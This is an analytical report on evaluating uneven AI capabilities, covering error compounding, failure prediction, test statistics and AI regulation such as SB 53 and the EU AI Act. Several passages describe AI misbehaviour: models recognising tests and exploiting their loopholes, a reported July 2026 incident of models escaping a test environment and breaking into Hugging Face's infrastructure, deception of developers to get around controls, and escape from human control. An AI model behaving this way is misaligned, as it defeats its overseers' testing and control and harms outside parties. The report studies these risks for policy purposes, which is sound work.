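Some of the difference comes from errors compounding over the parts of a job, as they do over an agent's steps. If a client rejects a project when any of its five parts is unacceptable, a system that does each part acceptably 48% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 2.5% of such projects. A system can therefore succeed at nearly half of single tasks but only a few percent of whole projects, even if the work is otherwise the same.

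Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require video, sound or three-dimensional models, while GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle better. GDPval counts a task in the model's favour if an expert prefers its work to a human's or sees no difference, though a client still might not be able to use it. The Remote Labor Index scores a nearly finished project the same as an empty file. An employer with many small, well-described writing tasks should give more weight to GDPval, and one that wants to hand over whole design projects should look at the Remote Labor Index.

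Many employers will find that neither test covers much of what their staff do. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports on a comparison of AI agent benchmarks with the activities and skills in human jobs. GDPval covered the most, at 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of skills but only 56.5% of activities.

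For the remaining activities, there is no error rate to put into the formula. Suppose a system makes errors in 4.35% of the tasks that a test covers, and those tasks make up 70% of a job. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the overall error rate could be between 3% and 33%.

### The evaluation gap and whose fault it is

All these cases are examples of the evaluation gap between tests before release and actual use. Bengio and colleagues report another reason for this gap in the *International AI Safety Report*. Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. More representative tasks will not fix this if the model can still tell that it is being tested.

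One objection is that some of these gaps reflect poor interfaces or untrained users rather than the model, and the Oxford study gives this considerable support. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition when they had the full description, and some participants steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistakes. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else. The choice of model also made little difference to users' results. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

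Gans's bridge analogy gives a theoretical reason to expect large gains from better interfaces. A walker who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, and so benefit from a bridge that would be too dangerous to cross blindfolded. An interface that reliably showed which answers were guesses would let users benefit from a model in the same way. It would help most with systems that are almost good enough to use without checking.

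But training users may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and other physicians, despite their training, did worse with AI assistance than the AI did alone. It is also hard to separate the model from the conversation. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because she never asked about a stiff neck can't blame the patient for not mentioning it. Asking the right questions is one of her skills, and a chatbot that advises the public needs the same skill. Giving opposite advice in response to nearly identical messages is also a fault in the model.

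An experiment could separate these causes better than existing studies do. Researchers could give the same model to two groups of patients, one using an ordinary chat window and the other an interface that asks about symptoms in a fixed order. They could then repeat the comparison with a newer model. If the interface closed most of the gap, a hospital could fix the problem without waiting for the next model. If only the newer model helped, redesign or user training would not make the old one suitable. Patients would be equally badly advised in either case, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing any such system with real users before it is released for patient care.

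## Whether failures can be predicted

Suppose a tax office wants a language model to draft replies to taxpayers' letters. It may ask what share of the replies will contain mistakes, whether a particular reply will contain one, what next year's model will be able to do, and whether the model can flag replies that it is likely to get wrong. Good evidence on one of these questions can be poor evidence on another. For example, if the model makes mistakes in exactly 5% of its replies every month, the office can predict the error rate even if nobody can predict which replies will be wrong.

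At present, people mostly make such predictions informally, when they decide what to use a model for and how closely to check it.

### Consultants and a misleading answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in May and June 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and GPT-4, then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release.

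The other consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

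Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
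| Brand problem: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 also did the shoe tasks about a quarter faster. On the brand problem, the two groups with GPT-4 were right about 65% of the time overall, 19 percentage points less than the group without it. The consultants with training did worst, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups may be due to chance. The trained group spent the least time on the problem, averaging 26 minutes compared with 38 for those without AI.

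The graders who scored the arguments for coherence did not know the right answer, and they gave higher marks to wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 than to wrong ones written without it. A manager who judged recommendations by their arguments would therefore probably have had more trouble spotting the model's mistakes.

The 19-point drop shows how much harm a convincing wrong answer can do, even to experts in their own field. It doesn't show how often consultants face problems that lead the model to give such answers, because the researchers tested only one problem and chose it so that the model would get it wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that even in 2023 it was difficult to find a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and consultants would get right.

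GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, which may well solve the brand problem. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes a later experiment, not a replication, that compared many models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the work people did with a model's help was about equally good whichever model they used. One possible reason is that people don't know when to leave a better model's answer unchanged. Neither experiment shows how well consultants would do with a model from late 2026 on a problem chosen so that the model would get it wrong.

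### From one answer to the next

Most users see a few of a model's answers and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task.

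Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that changed someone's. People's inferences were regular enough that a small language model trained on the judgements could rank a pair that changed people's minds above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

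Vafa and colleagues point out that people's reasonable inferences about what a model can do can make a better model worse to use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this, asks it only arithmetic questions and never gets a wrong answer. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and trusts it with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first model at everything.

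The researchers then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when the researchers assumed that people would use a model they thought more likely than not to be right, and worst when they assumed that people required 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

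The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, while GPT-4 scored 0.379. The score at this threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong, and these values imply that their confidence on those questions averaged a little over 60% for both models. The researchers also drew the question pairs for this comparison at random, so most pairs were unrelated, and the scores probably reflect what people expected of any model more than what they inferred from an answer. Still, the data show that people expected both large and small models to succeed on many questions they got wrong.

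An earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), supports the same conclusion. People expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

These models are all old, and people may have since learned to judge models better. But the leading models of late 2026 still tend to do worst on the kinds of question that people find easiest, so someone who trusts a model with an easy task because it succeeded at a hard one will probably still make mistakes.

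### Averages and single cases

Tests could replace some of this guesswork. An average score predicts how often a system will succeed on similar cases, but not which ones it will fail. It can also be a poor guide to how the system will score on other tests of the same ability. One version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that were all supposed to test reasoning.

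Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report these scores in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, where they try to predict whether an AI system will answer a given question correctly. Their method, which Prunty and colleagues later adapted, rates the demands of each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains.

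GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's level on each scale. For example, a model is at level 4 in logical reasoning if it correctly answers about half of the questions that require level 4 in logical reasoning and no more than level 4 in any other ability.

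These levels explain much of the spread in the DeepSeek model's scores. The model's level was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. The benchmark on which it scored 90.5% typically requires levels 2 and 1, respectively, while the one on which it scored 13.3% often requires level 4 or 5.

For each model, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate the model's probability of answering a question correctly. The program uses the question's 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The table shows how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong, the same measure that Wong and colleagues used for the sepsis alerts. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

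The last column is an illustration. It assumes that a model fails 16% of the time, as OpenAI's o1 did on these questions, that the predicted risks follow bell curves, and that a person checks the riskiest fifth of the answers.

| Where the questions come from | Correct ranking | Calibration error | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training the program | 84% | 0.01 | about 60% |
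| New tasks | 81% | 0.02 | about 55% |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 0.04 | about 47% |

The predictions are useful, since checking a random fifth of the answers would catch only 20% of the failures. But on a new benchmark, about one in ten of the unchecked answers would still be wrong.

Because the calibration errors are small, the program's predicted success rate over many questions should be within a few percentage points of the true one, although errors in opposite directions on different benchmarks may partly cancel out.

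The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to measure how well the program ranked questions by GPT-4o's chance of success, rather than the share of predictions that were right. It also appears to come from tasks covered in the program's training, and GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models.

Much of the success may not depend on the scales themselves. A language model trained directly on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks and only slightly worse on new ones (79%), though its predicted probabilities were less accurate. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the paper, acknowledges that the improvement in ranking was modest. However, people can read the demand scales, and predictions based on them worsened much less on new benchmarks.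 Training also took far less computation: four seconds per model on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a specialised processor for the language model, according to an earlier version of the paper (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

The method works least well for models that reason step by step when they are tested on new benchmarks, which is where a regulator would most want it. Its ranking got worse by 5 to 11 points for these models, compared with 1 to 6 points for the others. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the questions left many combinations of demands untested and included too few very hard ones. If so, more varied questions would help. The tests also covered only text, and even the newest of the 15 models are now almost two years old.

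The program can learn that a model is weak at counting objects, but probably not which picture the model will miscount. This weakness may be harder to fix. In *Humanity's First Exam*, leading models often failed one version of an easy question but got three close variants right. Such variants would presumably get nearly the same demand ratings, so the program would predict nearly the same chance of success for all four.

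Testers also cannot assume that all tasks in one subject are equally safe. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and concluded that testers must check each task separately.

### What the next model will be able to do

Predicting how an untested model will perform is harder because nobody has any of its answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger, so tests of smaller models give little warning of them. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps may result from how the tests are scored.

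Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently of the others. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 90%. A researcher who counts only completely correct answers sees almost none and then a surge, which they could have forecast by tracking the steady rise in accuracy per digit.

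A user who needs all ten digits to be correct still sees a sudden jump in performance. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues therefore helps forecasters but does little to reduce the effect on users. It helps forecasters only if someone is already measuring the right thing, which is unlikely for an ability nobody has thought to test.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) mentions this dispute and examines a related question, whether models' success rates at work tasks fall steeply or gently as the tasks get longer. If they fall steeply, as METR found for software, each improvement in the models moves a narrow band of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success. If they fall gently, each improvement raises success rates a little for tasks of every length. The paper calls the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide.

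In one study, 41 models attempted 12,078 examples of written work, based on 6,648 tasks in the US occupational database O\*NET. Workers with experience of the task rated each result from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of results scored 7 or higher.

Success rates declined gently with task length, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Newer models did better than older ones by roughly the same amount at every length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), the findings suggest that crashing waves are "the exception, not the rule."

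This is fairly good evidence that tasks of the same length do not all become possible at once. It is weaker evidence about individual tasks, because the average would still rise smoothly if a thousand tasks each jumped from failure to success at a different time. Only five of the 41 models attempted each example, so the study can't track most tasks across model generations.

The raters may also have missed mistakes, particularly in long work that is tedious to check. The graders at Boston Consulting Group gave good marks to well-argued wrong answers, and if these raters did the same, the true decline with length would be steeper. The sample also excludes tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%.

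Success also varied by type of work, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. In about half of the occupational groups, task length had no statistically significant effect on success. Mertens and colleagues infer that the relationship found in one field does not carry over to another, so both their result and METR's could be right.

If the trend continues, they expect models to do 88% to 97% of these tasks acceptably by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because progress could slow. Their data end in 2025 and can't show whether the models of 2026 kept to the trend. Even a correct forecast would give only a success rate over thousands of tasks, so a hospital couldn't use it to predict whether next year's model will still confuse two particular drugs.

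### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

If a model's stated confidence reliably indicated when it would fail, most other predictions would matter less. Its confidence would have to match its success rate, so that it succeeds about 70% of the time when it says 70%. It would also have to be lower for tasks the model fails than for tasks it completes. Anyone with records of past results can correct confidence that is generally too high or too low, for instance by treating a stated 90% as 70%, but no such correction helps if the model states the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails.

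In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models seemed to be improving.

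In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned a dollar for each accepted contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The models could complete about half of the contracts, so a model that correctly predicted which ones it could complete would average about 50 cents per contract offered, and one that accepted every contract would earn about nothing.

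GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, which raised its profits. It had become more cautious, but no better at recognising which tasks it could do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they lost money because those estimates were too high.

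The models' estimates did not generally improve as they worked on a task. In a third experiment, ten models reported their confidence after every step of long software tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the beginning, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident along the way. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first two experiments, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning to get estimates made in advance, so those results may understate what the models could do.

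Evidence from 2026 suggests only limited improvement. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues on the GAIA benchmark, newer agents had improved only at estimating their overall success rate, and users could already have corrected errors in those estimates themselves.

*SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and people could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, while people were right more often when they were more confident. People's ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility also clearly indicated how well the models would do. Human judgement can therefore help to predict a model's failures in some fields, although people's own results on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* did not help to predict them.

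An office could instead have a model check finished work. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting a necessary step, but kept the right answer. GPT-5 detected that something was wrong in 51.6% of these solutions and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, in 83.4%. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular argument and credited the student with an equation the student had never written. People detected 74.5% of the flaws, though only in the easier problems.

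The models caught at least 97.4% of solutions in which the answer was also wrong, so they are useful checkers for problems of this kind. But Sun and colleagues found that the models often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. This works when the checker can solve the problem, but if it would make the same mistake as the model it is checking, it will probably approve the wrong answer.

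### What a regulator could rely on

A regulator could now rely on one of the four predictions, the average error rate, within limits. If an independent tester draws 1,000 cases at random from the intended use and finds mistakes in 5% of them, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. This estimate applies only to the version, settings and tools tested, and only while the cases remain similar. It does not show whether anyone could have foreseen a particular mistake, which can matter for liability.

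Predictions about single cases are good enough to help decide which answers a person should check first, but they are too weak to justify leaving the other answers unchecked where one mistake could kill someone. Forecasts of future models can help governments plan for changes in the labour market, but a regulator should not approve a new version based on a trend. The regulator should also ignore a model's stated confidence unless the provider has shown, on cases from the same use, that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

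## Risk assessment when strengths and weaknesses are far apart

A model's known error rate is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, though it may be enough for deciding whether a tax office can use the model to draft letters. The risk of misuse depends on the model's best performance in the abilities a misuser needs, because misusers can discard its failures. People who rely on the model for honest work are exposed to those failures, so the risk of accidents depends on how reliable the model is at the weakest ability the work requires.

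Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 3% of attempts and handles 97% of a pharmacy's prescriptions correctly, and that each result is independent of the others. Someone who can make 100 attempts at the harmful task, and can tell when one has worked, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The pharmacy has the same chance of getting at least one of 100 prescriptions wrong. Averaging can hide both risks, because the model looks harmless if testers average the 3% with its other poor results, and dependable if they average the 97% with its other good results.

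Two models with the same average performance can also be dangerous in different ways. Morris and colleagues imagine one that is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong, and another that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safeguards.

### The argument from a missing step

Weaknesses can seem reassuring. If a system is bad at planning, perhaps it can't carry out a catastrophic attack, however good it is at programming. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

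1. A harmful project consists of several steps, and it fails if any of them fails.
2. The system is very bad at one of these steps.
3. No person or tool will do that step for it.
4. The system gets only one attempt at the step.

If all four are true, the project will probably fail. The table shows the arithmetic for a project with five independent steps.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
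|---|---|---|
| The system succeeds at each step 90% of the time | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| Its success rate at one step falls to 10% | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 | 6.6% |
| A person or tool reliably does that step instead | 0.9⁴ | 65.6% |
| The system can try that step 20 times | 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) | 58% |

Catastrophic actions usually take several steps. Morris and colleagues note that complex ones rarely depend on one narrow skill and instead require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

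It is harder to know whether the system is bad at a step the project needs. Many of the best-documented weaknesses concern pictures, which an attack carried out entirely in computer code may not involve. Weaknesses can also disappear within months, as the one on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles largely did in 2026.

For misuse, the third premise of the argument usually fails, because misuse by definition involves a person. Suppose this person can always do the step that the system is bad at, but has only a 10% chance at each of the other four. Alone, the person would succeed 0.01% of the time. With the system, the person would succeed 65.6% of the time. The system on its own would succeed 6.6% of the time, so testing it alone would miss nearly all of the danger. Assessors should therefore test the system together with people and ordinary tools, and record both which steps it can do and whether it finished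 the project.

The last premise holds only for some steps. If the system can tell whether an attempt worked and failing has few consequences, 20 tries almost make up for the weakness. Retrying doesn't help in the same way if a failed attempt alerts the victim. The argument is therefore most convincing for a system that acts alone and has to succeed on the first try.

Morris and colleagues suggest that uneven abilities could make an AI system safer in one way and more dangerous in another. A very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans without people filling the gaps, which would make it less likely to escape their control than a more even system. But a system that is superhuman at coding and has little awareness of context may also lack the common sense to operate safely. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, and worry that such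 a system could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They leave the question of how unevenness relates to actual harm to future research.

Both suggestions could be right, because an unfinished plan can still do damage. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. An agent that can't write the necessary code fails at the start and harms nobody, but one that writes excellent code and doesn't check the backup may get far enough to delete the only copy.

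The more reassuring suggestion also relies on people supervising an uneven system closely. In the same paper, Morris and colleagues warn that users impressed by a system's strengths may overestimate how well it does at its weakest tasks and trust it too much.

One recommendation is to track the general floor of a model's abilities as well as its peaks, because a higher floor makes new dangerous peaks more likely and complex plans easier to carry out. A falling jaggedness index could therefore mean fewer bizarre accidents but more capacity for serious misuse.

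### What testing can establish

If a system passes every one of n independent tests, testers can rule out a high failure rate but not a low one. When the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

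p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. With 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%. To get the limit down to one in a million, they need about three million clean tests, which is rarely practical when an expert has to check each answer.

The tests have to be independent. The best models tend to get the same questions wrong every time, so asking 100 questions three times each provides little more information than asking them once, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 1%.

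The test cases must also be as varied as those the system handles in use, and in the same proportions. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a rare disease, and a system fails on half of them but never on anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, so a test on 300 representative patients has a 22% chance of showing no failures (0.995³⁰⁰). If it shows none, the testers would correctly conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but they would not know that patients with the rare disease have a 50% chance of a wrong answer.

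A test set that contains nobody with the disease will never show a failure, whatever its size. After 30,000 clean tests, the formula would give a limit of 0.01%, a fiftieth of the true rate. A test on just ten patients with the disease would reveal the problem 99.9% of the time. Testers who know which kinds of case might cause trouble can learn far more from a few of each than from a huge general sample.

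Clean results are even less reassuring when testers are checking whether a model can do something dangerous. Suppose it succeeds at a harmful task in 0.3% of attempts. Testers who try 100 times have about a 74% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of at least one. The attacker may also have better software around the model or find a more effective prompt. Some models can also recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a clean result may not reflect how they would behave in use.

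### Compute and capability thresholds

Developers can test a model only once it exists, but they know much earlier how much computing power its training will take, which makes training compute a convenient trigger for legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act also sets a compute threshold, above which it presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk.

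Compute is a rough guide to a model's general ability, since models trained with more of it tend to do better on most tests. But it doesn't show which skills a model has, so it cannot separate a model that is unusually good at hacking from one that is unusually good at poetry. A small model with one dangerous skill can stay below the compute threshold. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses when it answers. Yet Kelly and colleagues found that some models become much more reliable without further training when they get more time to reason. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

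Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds based on what a model can do in tests, and describe the precautions the developers will take if a model reaches one. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Several also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It seems right to act when tests can't rule out a danger, without waiting for them to confirm it, because a test that finds no danger proves little. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work after its Astra model reached a critical threshold for cyber abilities.

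These frameworks are designed to detect very high performance on a short list of abilities. They can miss an ability that isn't on the list, or several moderate abilities that are dangerous together. They are not meant to catch a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The companies also choose their own thresholds, and in most places they can change them freely.

### SB 53 and the EU duties

SB 53 makes part of this system compulsory. It took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Developers above the compute threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from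 using models internally. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

The law does not set capability thresholds or require approval before release. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to check their claims. They see the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws.

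SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a medical chatbot recommended wrong doses that killed 60 patients over a year, this would probably not count. The law therefore covers risks from a model's strongest abilities and from loss of control, and largely leaves risks from its weaknesses to other rules.

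The EU's duties are broader. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Systemic risk can include harm to public health or safety that spreads through the many products built on one model. If a popular model confused two drugs, every medical product built on it might make the same mistake, so the duties could in principle cover a model's serious weaknesses. But these duties are unlikely to catch a mistake that occurs only with one hospital's scanner. Such a mistake falls more under the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists as postponed until at least December 2027.

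The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained formal powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). At the end of August it reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they test for cybersecurity risks and what prevents their models from taking unsanctioned actions (Mondaq, 2026).

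| Rule | Can catch | Tends to miss | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | High ceilings in the abilities the developer tests for | Unlisted abilities, dangerous combinations, everyday mistakes | Mostly voluntary, but compulsory for large developers in California |
| SB 53 | Undisclosed catastrophic risks, broken commitments, incidents with severe harm | Everyday mistakes, near misses, models below the compute threshold | In force |
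| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Dangerous abilities and weaknesses that spread through many products | Mistakes that arise in one workplace, models outside the systemic-risk class | In force and enforceable |

Other American states are following California. New York passed a law in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to largely match SB 53, according to the privacy association IAPP. Illinois has a similar law. A bipartisan draft in Congress would override such state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. But nobody has formally introduced the draft (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

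### An escape that California did not count

An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the EU's rules required a report, though they might not require one for future incidents. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

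Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's parameters, death or injury after loss of control, and harm from a materialised catastrophic risk.

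The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies depends on how the models got out and how much danger this revealed. LawAI, an institute for law and AI, thinks it is far from clear whether the incident triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois.

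An escape that injures nobody is valuable evidence for a risk assessor, because it shows how capable a model is at its best before anyone gets hurt. A law that requires reports only after injuries misses most of this evidence. SB 53 is inconsistent about this. Its section on whistleblowers counts the theft of a model's parameters as a critical safety incident even if the theft only damages property, but its section on reporting does not.

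After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

### What the remedies cost

Where tests already exist, the easiest improvement is to publish a capability profile instead of an average score. A hospital could then see that a model with a high overall score is bad at reading charts. Attackers could also see which model is best at hacking, so developers may have to give some results only to regulators. Morris and colleagues accept that a profile might confuse ordinary users.

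Testing each type of case separately takes many more tests. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of 20 types, testers need about 6,000 tests without a failure, instead of the 300 needed for a single overall rate. If an expert spends ten minutes checking each answer, that takes 1,000 hours, and most of the work may have to be repeated for a new version of the model. A hospital could reduce the work by testing heavily only where a mistake would be dangerous. But testing by type finds failures only in types of case that somebody thought of.

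In a staged release, a provider gives a system to a small group of users first and expands access if nothing serious goes wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to a serious failure. A first stage of 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A stage of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance, but it will cause three serious failures on average. A full release with ten million requests a day would cause about 1,000 on the first day, so the 30,000-request stage is clearly better if the provider can detect the failures. However, staging delays access for everyone else who would have benefited, and the first users bear the risk for later ones.

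Staged release is less useful against misuse, because providers normally choose trustworthy people for the first stage. The first users may also bring different cases from later ones, which is one source of the evaluation gap. Staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test.

Monitoring after release can find kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, but it can be expensive to run. Suppose a system handles a million requests a day, of which 100 go seriously wrong. An automatic monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 10,100 requests a day, and fewer than 1% of those will be real failures. Staff have to read the flagged requests, which intrudes on users' privacy. A monitor also can't catch a mistake that looks like a good answer, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, until someone learns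 what happened to the patient.

Incident reporting lets companies learn from each other's accidents, and it costs little compared with testing. LawAI argues that it also helps governments catch up with what companies know about AI, since companies may be reluctant to disclose serious incidents voluntarily. But it works only after something has gone wrong, and reports don't give a failure rate unless someone also counts how often people use the system. If one model has ten reports and another has two, the first may just have more users or a more honest provider.

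SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which may make companies more candid but limits what the public learns. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the incidents will be anonymised and combined, so a hospital could not use it to find out whether a model it is about to buy has had problems.

Lawmakers also have to decide how serious an incident must be to require a report. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit makes sense, because the few important reports would get lost if companies had to report every wrong answer. California could add a narrow category for near misses, such as any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission. That would have covered the Hugging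 Face break-in but not ordinary errors, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture.

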